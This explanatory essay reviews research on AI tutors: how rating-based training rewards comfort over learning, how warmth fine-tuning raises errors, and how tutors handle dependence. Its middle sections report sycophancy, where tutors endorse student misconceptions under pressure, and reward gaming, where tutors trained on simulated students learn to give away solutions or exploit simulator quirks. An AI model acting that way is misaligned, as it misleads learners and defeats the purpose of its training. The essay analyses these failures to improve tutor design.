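*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared what 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard learned with what they thought they had learned. For two classes in the twelfth week, the researchers randomly split the students in each course between two rooms. In one room, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved each example problem. In the other, students tried each problem in small groups and then saw the same solution. The rooms swapped methods for the second class, so every student experienced both.

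Each class ended with a short survey and a 12-question test. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. This means the average student in the active class outscored about 68% of those in the lecture, yet rated her learning lower than about 71% of them did. Students also said they would rather have all their physics classes as lectures.

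Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, and that the smooth lecture gave them a false sense of understanding. In interviews described in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Ruth might react the same way to a tutor that asks her a question when she wanted the next step.

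In a related experiment, reported by Carpenter and colleagues in 2013, a fluent lecturer made students feel they had learned more but did not raise their test scores. The lively computer voice in Fountoukidou and colleagues' experiment had much the same effect. None of these experiments varied how kind the teacher was, but they matter here because training a tutor on ratings rewards whatever raises ratings, including a smooth delivery that teaches nothing extra.

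Students' impressions of how much they have learned are sometimes accurate. In a similar experiment, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active session. They had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. Other results are closer to Harvard's. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that an active statistics workshop was associated with greater knowledge and confidence but not greater satisfaction, although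 only 39 students filled in the questionnaire.

In a Harvard news article, *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019), Deslauriers says that student evaluations seem completely uncorrelated with actual learning. If so, choosing between two tutors by their ratings is no better than choosing at random. The Harvard experiment suggests that ratings could be worse than chance when beginners choose between an easy lesson and a demanding one.

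The finding that students are less satisfied with programming hints when they have to reflect first is weaker than it appears. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials in an online programming course. In the first, with 33 active users, students asked to reflect before a hint rated 54% of the hints helpful, compared with 61% for students who got hints without any questions. That difference could easily be due to chance.

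The second trial had 64 active users. When students requested a hint, the system asked half of them only what the bug might be. It asked the others the same question, plus how the bug affected the program and how they might fix it. The longer set of questions led to more reflections that proposed a fix (p = 0.002), but also to lower ratings for the hints (p = 0.017). These p-values are probably too small, because the analysis treated every reflection and rating as independent even though many came from the same students. The system also used each student's reflection to write the hint, so the two groups may have received different hints.

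Students in both groups were equally likely to solve the problem on their next attempt, and nobody took an unassisted test, so we can't tell from the trial whether either group learned more.

### How ratings change a model

Choi and colleagues argue that training AI models on users' preferences will favour convenience over learning. The usual method has three steps:

1. People read two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
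2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score.
3. The tutor writes many replies, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to people's choices. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

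A tutor could reply in two ways to Ruth's earlier mistake of turning 3x + 7 = 22 into 3x = 29. Reply A comforts her and explains that subtracting 7 from both sides gives 3x = 15. Reply B asks her to work out what 3x must be for 3x + 7 to equal 22. If 70% of people prefer A, the formula scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That gap would be the same even if students who got reply B did twice as well on Friday's test, because the people choosing never see the test results.

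The 70% figure is invented but plausible. In the Harvard experiment, students in the lecture rated how much they felt they had learned 0.56 standard deviations higher than students in the active class did. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the lecture would give a higher rating than one from the active class about 65% of the time.

Training can also exaggerate a preference. Developers use a setting called β to limit how far the tutor can move from its original behaviour, and a lower β allows a bigger change. If training goes as far as β allows, it multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). The table shows how often a tutor would end up giving the comforting reply if it started out giving both replies equally often.

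| People who prefer the comforting reply | Tutor gives it, β = 0.5 | Tutor gives it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Both values of β are realistic. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) call 0.5 a common value in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, and used 0.1 for their own tutor. They used direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model but in theory has the same solution. Real training usually stops before reaching that solution and has to balance many kinds of message, so the shift would be less extreme. But a tutor could still almost stop asking a useful question that 30% of people preferred.

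Developers could use the same method but ask experienced teachers which reply will help Ruth solve the next equation alone, rather than asking people which reply they like. If 70% of the teachers chose the question, the difference in scores would be −0.85 and training would push the tutor toward asking the question instead. Teachers can be wrong about what works, but they would at least be judging whether a reply helps the student learn.

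### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

Ratings reward many qualities at once, so they can't show what warmth does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change only warmth. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five language models, training them to imitate the rewritten replies without using ratings.

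The researchers tested the original and warm versions of each model on four tasks, using questions with definite answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task, and the warm versions made more mistakes on every task.

| Task | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite a common misconception | 8.4 |
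| Questions about conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the message also said that the user was sad, and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. When the message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.

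A warm tutor is supposed to help students who are upset and mistaken. If Ruth writes that she feels hopeless at algebra and thinks 3x = 29, her message contains both of the cues associated with extra errors, distress and a mistaken belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made fewer errors than the warm models throughout. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics tests, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on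 general knowledge.

The mathematics result suggests that a warm tutor could usually still solve Ruth's equation. The greater risk may be that it doesn't correct her when she says 29, even though it can work out that 3x = 15. The experiment didn't test this directly, because its mathematics test included no mistaken students.

Most designers make a tutor warm by changing its instructions. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with three models, accuracy also tended to fall, but by less and not in every test. When the message contained a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

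These results don't show that friendly tutors teach badly. The models were general chatbots from 2024 answering single questions, with no teaching goal and no students. The warmth they were trained to show also included validating language as well as empathy and an informal tone, and a model that learns to validate people may well learn to validate their mistakes. A tutor could reassure a student that "this step catches a lot of people out" without suggesting that 29 is right.

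Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They don't know whether either method would preserve both qualities. For now, a company that makes its tutor warmer should test it again on messages from students who are wrong and upset, because standard tests may not detect a loss of accuracy.

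### Tutors that agree with mistakes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise a user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that sycophancy is especially harmful in tutoring because students trust the tutor and rarely check what it tells them.

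EduFrameTrap is a benchmark built from 360 misconceptions in six subjects. In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then presses the tutor to agree. The student may appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), ask the tutor to spare her feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") or defend the mistake with advanced jargon. The tutor fails if its next reply endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction. A kind or cautious reply passes if it corrects the mistake.

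| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 failed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea to spare her feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All conversations | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models, both from 2025, failed about equally often overall but for different reasons. GPT-5.2 gave way most often when disagreement might hurt the student's feelings, as one would expect from a model trained to be pleasant. Claude had more trouble with jargon, failing 26% of the mathematics conversations that contained it. The student's apparent confidence had little effect on GPT-5.2.

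These rates depend heavily on who does the marking. Kasneci and Kasneci had both models judge every reply. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic, while Claude flagged 14.1% of them. The two researchers then reviewed all 530 replies on which the models disagreed and judged 520 sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that neither model had flagged and judged 10 sycophantic. If the same proportion of the unchecked, unflagged replies were sycophantic, the overall rate would be about 23%, with a range of 19% to 29% because the check was small. A reviewer who was more lenient about tactful wording would get a much lower figure.

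The benchmark has no pressure-free conversations for comparison, so some of these failures might have happened without pressure. It also doesn't compare warm and neutral versions of the same tutor or test whether real students keep their misconceptions.

Kasneci and Kasneci discuss some reasonable objections. A tutor may be right to follow a teacher's notation even if it would normally use another. Blunt correction can also make some students give up, so a softer reply may be good teaching even if it leaves part of the mistake for later. In reply, they put no limit on how gently a tutor may correct a mistake, as long as it doesn't tell the student that the mistake is right. This seems a fair rule for a single fact, but it is harder to apply to a long essay, where a good teacher often ignores several errors to concentrate on one.

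Real people can also draw a model into their mistakes without asking it to agree. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 adults, aged 50 on average, puzzles about which items matter most for survival. Each person ranked the items, discussed them with GPT-4o and then ranked them again. The first rankings included an average of about 2.2 items that experts would have left out.

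GPT-4o gave worse advice to people who started with worse rankings. Each extra wrong item in a person's first ranking was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's recommendations. When GPT-4o repeated more of a person's errors, their final ranking also tended to be less accurate. If AI tutors behave the same way, the students who most need correction will get the least reliable help.

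Koyuturk and colleagues also showed all participants a video about sycophancy, then taught half of them ways to avoid it, such as leaving their own opinions out of a question and asking for criticism. After this training, GPT-4o was less likely to put a person's wrong items in the same positions, but it repeated just as many of them overall. Teaching students to write better prompts may therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

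The copying may come mostly from language models' tendency to reuse whatever is already in a conversation, rather than from being tuned to please. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that this tendency could explain part of their result. If so, a tutor with a cold manner might repeat Ruth's mistake just as often. One possible remedy is to have the tutor solve the problem before it sees her answer.

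### Training tutors to teach

Developers could avoid the problem with ratings by rewarding a tutor for what students learn, but test scores are noisy and slow to collect. A company can confirm that 70% of people prefer one reply to another by having about 47 people compare them, which might take an afternoon. Confirming that one version of a tutor raises delayed test scores by 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 students for each version, and the company has to wait for the test. Training takes thousands of comparisons, so researchers have mostly used predictions of how students will do instead.

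Scarlatos and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to tutor mathematics. For each point in a set of tutoring conversations, they collected several possible replies from human tutors and language models. A program estimated the chance that the student's next answer would be correct after each reply. GPT-4o rated the teaching quality of each reply, including whether it was accurate, gave useful hints, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. The researchers averaged the two scores and trained the model to prefer replies with higher averages.

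| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Teaching score (out of 10) | Replies rated encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 7.0 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.4 | 89% |
| Llama before training | 43% | 7.2 | 62% |
| Llama after training | 65% | 9.4 | 92% |

The trained tutor was more encouraging than before, so training for student success doesn't have to make a tutor cold. But encouragement was part of the teaching score, so these results don't show that it helped students answer correctly.

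The tutor improved its predicted success rate mainly by asking for smaller steps. In one conversation, a student was struggling to calculate the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen. GPT-4o worked out the cost of half a dozen and asked for the total profit, while the trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2. A smaller step may be what a confused student needs. But a tutor can always raise the chance of a correct next answer by asking an easier question, which could remove the difficulties that help people remember.

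Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor for the result of a whole conversation. A language model played the student and tried to solve the problem afterwards. Other models judged whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether its help was suitable and encouraging. The reward was the student's success rate, minus a penalty λ if any judge rejected the conversation.

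Suppose a student always succeeds when the tutor gives away the answer, but succeeds 60% of the time when the tutor only gives hints. Without a penalty for giving away the answer, the rewards are 1 and 0.6, so training favours giving it away. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the reward for giving it away to 0.5, so training favours hints instead.

The results followed this logic closely. The table includes two existing models, GPT-4o and Google's LearnLM 2.0, for comparison.

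| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's success (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 | 4.3 | 0.9% |

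Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. Training a tutor only for success right after a conversation is therefore dangerous, just as training it for ratings is. With λ = 0.75, the tutor more than doubled the untrained model's effect on the student's success and gave away the solution about a third as often.

The training method also affected accuracy. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the same model to imitate good tutoring conversations, its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 75% to 66%. A version trained with rewards and a strict penalty scored 74%. Ibrahim and colleagues used imitation to make their models warm, so a useful next test would be whether rewarding warmth instead reduces accuracy less.

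Neither tutor taught real students in these experiments. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' study, the simulated student could still see the conversation when it retried the problem, so its success was closer to practice with help than to an unassisted test. Most of Scarlatos and colleagues' evidence comes from a program that predicted the answers of students simulated by GPT-3.5. Two people also ranked the tutors' replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. They ranked the trained tutor first on average, but hardly agreed with each other.

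Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor can learn to exploit the quirks of a simulated student. The simulated student may show confusion about something the underlying model already knows, which makes almost any explanation look effective. The adaptive Python course in Taiwan is more encouraging because it tested real students without help, but its algorithm only chose their problems and did not change the tutor's manner.

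Simulated students also never get discouraged and close the app. Training a tutor on them rewards kindness only where a judge scores it, so the tutor could lose whatever benefit warmth has in keeping students working. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest adding students' feelings and engagement to the reward. A safer target would be the later unassisted scores of everyone who started using the tutor, including those who gave up. This would reward the tutor for encouragement that kept Ruth practising long enough to learn more, but not for agreeing that 3x = 29.

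## Whether warmth makes students depend on the tutor

Encouragement that keeps Ruth practising also gives her more chances to depend on the tutor. If she pastes each equation into the chat and copies out the steps, she is over-relying on it for answers. If she opens it when she has no homework, because nobody else seems to listen to her, she may be becoming emotionally dependent on it. Either can happen without the other, since students can copy answers from a chatbot they feel nothing for, and Ruth could grow attached to a tutor that never gives her the answers.

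### Relying on the tutor for answers

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance and was published in the journal PNAS in 2025. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in sessions that covered about 15% of the curriculum. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

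During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. If the control group had averaged 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 on the exam, and the GPT Tutor group would have averaged 91 in practice and about 40 on the exam.

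Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't. Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team hadn't expected AI to harm learning.

Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The hints in GPT Tutor seem to have prevented the harm, though the teachers' input may also have helped. But GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without clearly improving exam scores, so it is not a good model for teaching either.

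The harm may grow with time. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. After students started using AI, they finished their homework 30% faster and scored 18% higher on it, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full drop appeared only after about two years.

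Strömberg and colleagues compared how scores changed when some students started using AI with how they changed for other students over the same period. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so this method works only if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A student who turns to AI because she has lost interest in school would probably have done worse anyway, and the method would count some of her decline as an effect of AI.

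### An experiment in which free access helped

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found the opposite of what the Turkish experiment would suggest. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, a second could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could question the tutor only after reading alone for 10 minutes. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

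Students with a tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without one. The researchers had predicted that the enforced reading would help, but the students with free access did best, scoring 0.34 above the control group. Those who had to wait scored only 0.13 above it, which could easily be due to chance.

Free access had an advantage of 0.21 standard deviations over delayed access. The abstract calls this significant, but the p-value was 0.066 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.42, so the advantage is less certain than that word suggests. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that free access did much harm, but weaker evidence that delaying access was harmful.

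Students with free access to the tutor started on their own, reading for nearly six minutes on average before asking anything. They then gradually asked more questions. Those who had to wait for access sent a burst of questions as soon as they got it. Fischer and colleagues think free access let students clear up each confusion as it arose.

Enjoyment was again a poor guide to learning. The students who had to wait were the only AI group to enjoy preparing for the test significantly more than the control group, and the only one without a significant gain in scores. However, enjoyment did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

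| Who had AI | Work done with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students with GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Turkish students with GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |
| Chinese students who started using AI | 18% higher | 20% lower in monthly exams |
| Berlin students with free access | No practice task | 8.6% higher |
| Berlin students with delayed access | No practice task | 3.4% higher, not significant |

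### Why the results differ

The students in Berlin had no exercises for the tutor to complete. They could ask it what a passage meant, but they still had to remember the answer. In Turkey, students could ask GPT Base for the solution to a problem instead of working it out themselves.

The Berlin students also had little to gain from a shortcut. They couldn't leave early, the test came straight after the study period, and they knew they would be paid for right answers. A student who copies a homework solution, by contrast, gets a good mark and a free evening, and the exam may be weeks away.

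The two experiments also restricted different things. GPT Tutor limited what the AI would reveal, while the delay in Berlin limited when students could use AI. Ruth might well benefit from a tutor that won't solve her equation but is available as soon as she gets stuck.

Age and self-control may also matter. In Berlin, students who cared less than average about avoiding boredom gained 0.50 standard deviations from having a tutor, while the others gained almost nothing. This was one of five such comparisons, which Fischer and colleagues call only suggestive. If the pattern is real, it counts against trying to win over easily bored students with a more entertaining tutor.

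I think the task and the incentives matter most, because they explain why the same kind of tool could replace students' effort in one place and support it in another. Researchers could test this by repeating the Berlin experiment with problems to solve and letting students leave when they finish.

None of these studies varied warmth. They show that students can over-rely on an AI that isn't especially friendly, and that limits on its help can prevent some of the harm. Warmth could increase over-reliance if students check a friendly tutor's answers less often, or reduce it if encouragement persuades them to try a problem before asking.

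### Does a warm manner increase reliance?

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested whether people are more likely to follow a warm AI assistant than a neutral one. In the study, 407 British adults read that a fictional city planned to build flood barriers and that experts recommended setting money aside for the risks. Each person approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and afterward they voted on the budget and rated the experts again.

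The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. With half of the people, it showed warmth by praising their questions and adding emojis. Separately, with half of them, it explained its points through their own work, studies or hobbies. People rated the warm versions as warmer.

Warmth made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In each of the four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed to rejecting it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed to approving it.

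Warmth also did not make the assistant more persuasive. When the assistant made no personal references, the warm version lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral version did (p = 0.031). When it referred to people's backgrounds, this disadvantage disappeared, but the warm version was still no more persuasive than the neutral version without personal references. The experiment had 80% power only for effects somewhat larger than the one it measured, so the 7 points may be an overestimate.

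Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise looked like an attempt to persuade. The neutral assistant may also have been warm enough already, since people rated its warmth above the scale's midpoint. Adding friendly touches to a modern language model may therefore change less than designers expect.

This is useful evidence against the idea that any friendly manner makes people give up their own judgement, but it does not rule out smaller effects. The published percentages imply that about 290 people first approved the budget. With that many people, the experiment would usually detect a rise of 16 percentage points in the share who switched, but could easily miss a rise of 10.

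It also didn't measure the kind of over-reliance that matters for Ruth. The budget had no correct answer, so people who switched weren't necessarily making a mistake. Nobody had anything at stake, and the session typically took 12 minutes. A student who has worked with the same tutor since September may trust it for reasons that a greeting and a few emojis can't provide.

Even if warmth doesn't change how much students rely on a tutor, it could lead them to accept more errors by making the tutor wrong more often. Suppose a neutral tutor is wrong in 10 replies out of 100 and a warm one in 17, roughly the increase that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found when they trained chatbots to be warm. If students accept 60% of each tutor's wrong statements, they accept 6 errors from the neutral tutor and about 10 from the warm one. A company could therefore do harm by releasing the warm tutor even if it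 found that students relied on both equally.

### Needing the tutor's company

The main evidence on emotional dependence comes from adults who used general chatbots, not from students with tutors. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Afterwards they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

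The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The engaging voice was the condition most like a warm tutor, so the result is evidence against the concern that a friendlier manner soon makes people dependent. With about 327 people for each way of talking to the chatbot, a simple comparison would usually detect an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations. The trial could still have missed a smaller effect, or a serious one confined to a few people.

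People who chose to use the chatbot more, however, tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers didn't assign people to use it more, so this result can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness or dependence. Lonely people may have had more reason to talk to it. Effects could also run both ways, with loneliness leading to more use and more use leaving less time for friends.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did find effects from changing a chatbot's behaviour. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had no chatbot or had 12 conversations about personal matters with one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them.

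People who had the agreeable chatbot preferred friends and family to AI as a source of advice by a smaller margin than people who had the neutral one. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 (d = 0.20). But they spent just as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them.

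The researchers think that people became less satisfied because the chatbot came so close to matching their friends. People felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 points with the agreeable one. This explanation rests on correlations within the trial.

People felt more and more understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. An AI tutor that remembers a student's mistakes and weekend plans might make her feel even more understood. The effects also weren't concentrated among people with few social ties, so a school couldn't protect its students by watching only the loneliest ones.

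Ibrahim and colleagues gave all the chatbots the same instructions about tone and varied only how they responded to people's opinions, so the trial is mainly evidence about agreement rather than warmth. The two weren't perfectly separated, because a second program removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies and probably made them a little colder. Still, a tutor that is kind to Ruth but tells her that 3x isn't 29 differs from the agreeable chatbot in the behavior the researchers set out to vary.

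The conversations were also unlike algebra tutoring. The researchers picked topics in which people were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because the chatbot's agreement was most likely to matter there. They measured where people preferred to go for advice, which isn't the same as depending on the chatbot.

In a separate experiment with 592 adults, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot left people feeling more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). This effect is smaller, but it may apply more directly to homework. If a tutor has the same effect on students, Ruth might stop asking her teacher for help even if she is still confused.

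A chatbot can also have good social effects. Stanford SCALE lists a 2026 trial by Cachia and colleagues in which students told to use an AI mental health app reported less loneliness and closer ties to their community. These results are self-reported, but they are evidence against the view that all supportive AI leads to isolation.

### England's rule against "I"

Worries about both kinds of dependence have already shaped official guidance. In *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for schools and colleges in England, the Department for Education expects AI products that students use to avoid statements such as "I think" and use phrases like "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". It makes an exception for short, clearly marked role play, for example in language practice.

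Besides the rule about "I", the department says products should avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, avoid trying to build personal relationships, and keep conversation to the learning task. It rules out flattery and expects time limits that students can't bypass. Products should also remind students that AI can't replace human relationships, and alert a school's safeguarding lead to signs of emotional dependence.

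The tutor that asks Ruth about her weekend would break these rules. They would probably allow it to tell her that the last step was hard and she handled it well, if that were true. The polite chemistry tutor's "Let's convert the units" is harder to judge, since "let's" could suggest that the program is a partner with its own intentions. Changing "the lungs" to "your lungs" would not raise this problem.

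Phillipson, the Education Secretary, explained the government's reasoning in January 2026 in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*. She said that AI that imitates human social cues can lead children to trust it too much and tell it too much. She added that experts and research supported this, but didn't name the research. The government had also consulted more than a thousand young people, who wanted AI to support their relationships with teachers and friends, not replace them. Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflect what students said.

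The rule about "I" is based on the assumption that the word makes a chatbot seem more human. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,485 American adults. Each person saw a system answer 20 questions on subjects such as medication, travel and cooking. It introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants saw only text, and the other half also heard a computer voice read it aloud.

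The voice significantly changed how human the system seemed, but the pronoun did not. The voice also made people rate the answers as more accurate. Its effect on human-likeness was small, about half a point on a 25-point scale, or roughly 0.13 standard deviations. In a sample of this size, the pronoun could have an effect nearly as large without being statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that the pronoun has no large effect than that its effect differs from the voice's.

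The evidence is also older than its date suggests, because Cohn and colleagues re-analysed part of the data from an experiment with 2,165 people that Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. Participants clicked on questions that the researchers had written and got scripted answers. One "I" before each answer is also a much weaker cue than a tutor telling Ruth "I was thinking about your test".

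In a podcast episode, *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) use this study and the trial by Fang and colleagues to question the rule. They acknowledge that both studies involved adults, but suggest that rules about wording may not address the real safety concern. Henkel helped build Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs on WhatsApp, so he has a practical interest in the rules. His team focused on keeping conversations on mathematics and passing worrying messages to an adult.

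I think they are right that the pronoun is a poor target. Other parts of the guidance have better support. The department expects products to hold back full solutions until a student has made a genuine attempt, which fits the Turkish results. It also wants products to remember what students tell them only when this helps with learning or monitoring. Children in Kory Westlund's experiment felt closer to a robot that, among other things, remembered what they had done together, though that isn't evidence of dependence.

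Teachers seem to make a similar distinction. In a 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues, which Stanford SCALE summarises, most teachers found AI tutors and study buddies acceptable. They worried about AI as a friend, parent or romantic partner, because children need some of the friction of real relationships to develop. A study buddy that greets Ruth each evening and asks how her day was could gradually take on the role of a friend without anyone deciding that it should.

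### The trial that is missing

No study described here has varied a tutor's warmth and tracked both dependence and unassisted learning for months. Without such a study, heavier use is hard to interpret. If warmth helps students learn by bringing them back more often, a successful warm tutor will increase use, but heavier use was also associated with loneliness and dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial. A school can't tell from a usage log whether Ruth's extra hour is algebra she would otherwise have skipped or time she would otherwise have spent with friends.

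Researchers could test whether warmth makes students depend on the tutor by randomly assigning them to a warm or a neutral tutor for a school year, with the same rules for when each gives help. They would need to record how often students ask for a solution before trying, and how often they accept a wrong one. Products that follow England's standards should already record some of the relevant data, including students' requests for the tutor to do their work, the time they spend using it and how much they share about themselves.

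Taking the tutor away for a week would be especially informative. A student who has learned to work alone would carry on, perhaps with more help from her teacher. One who relies on the tutor for answers might stop doing her homework or start copying from someone else. One who is emotionally dependent on it might miss it even during the holidays, when she has no homework. Tests taken without the tutor before that week, at the end of the year and some months later would show what each group had learned.

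Such a trial would have to be large, because serious dependence may affect only a few students. If it affected 5% of students with the neutral tutor and 8% with the warm one, researchers would need more than 1,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
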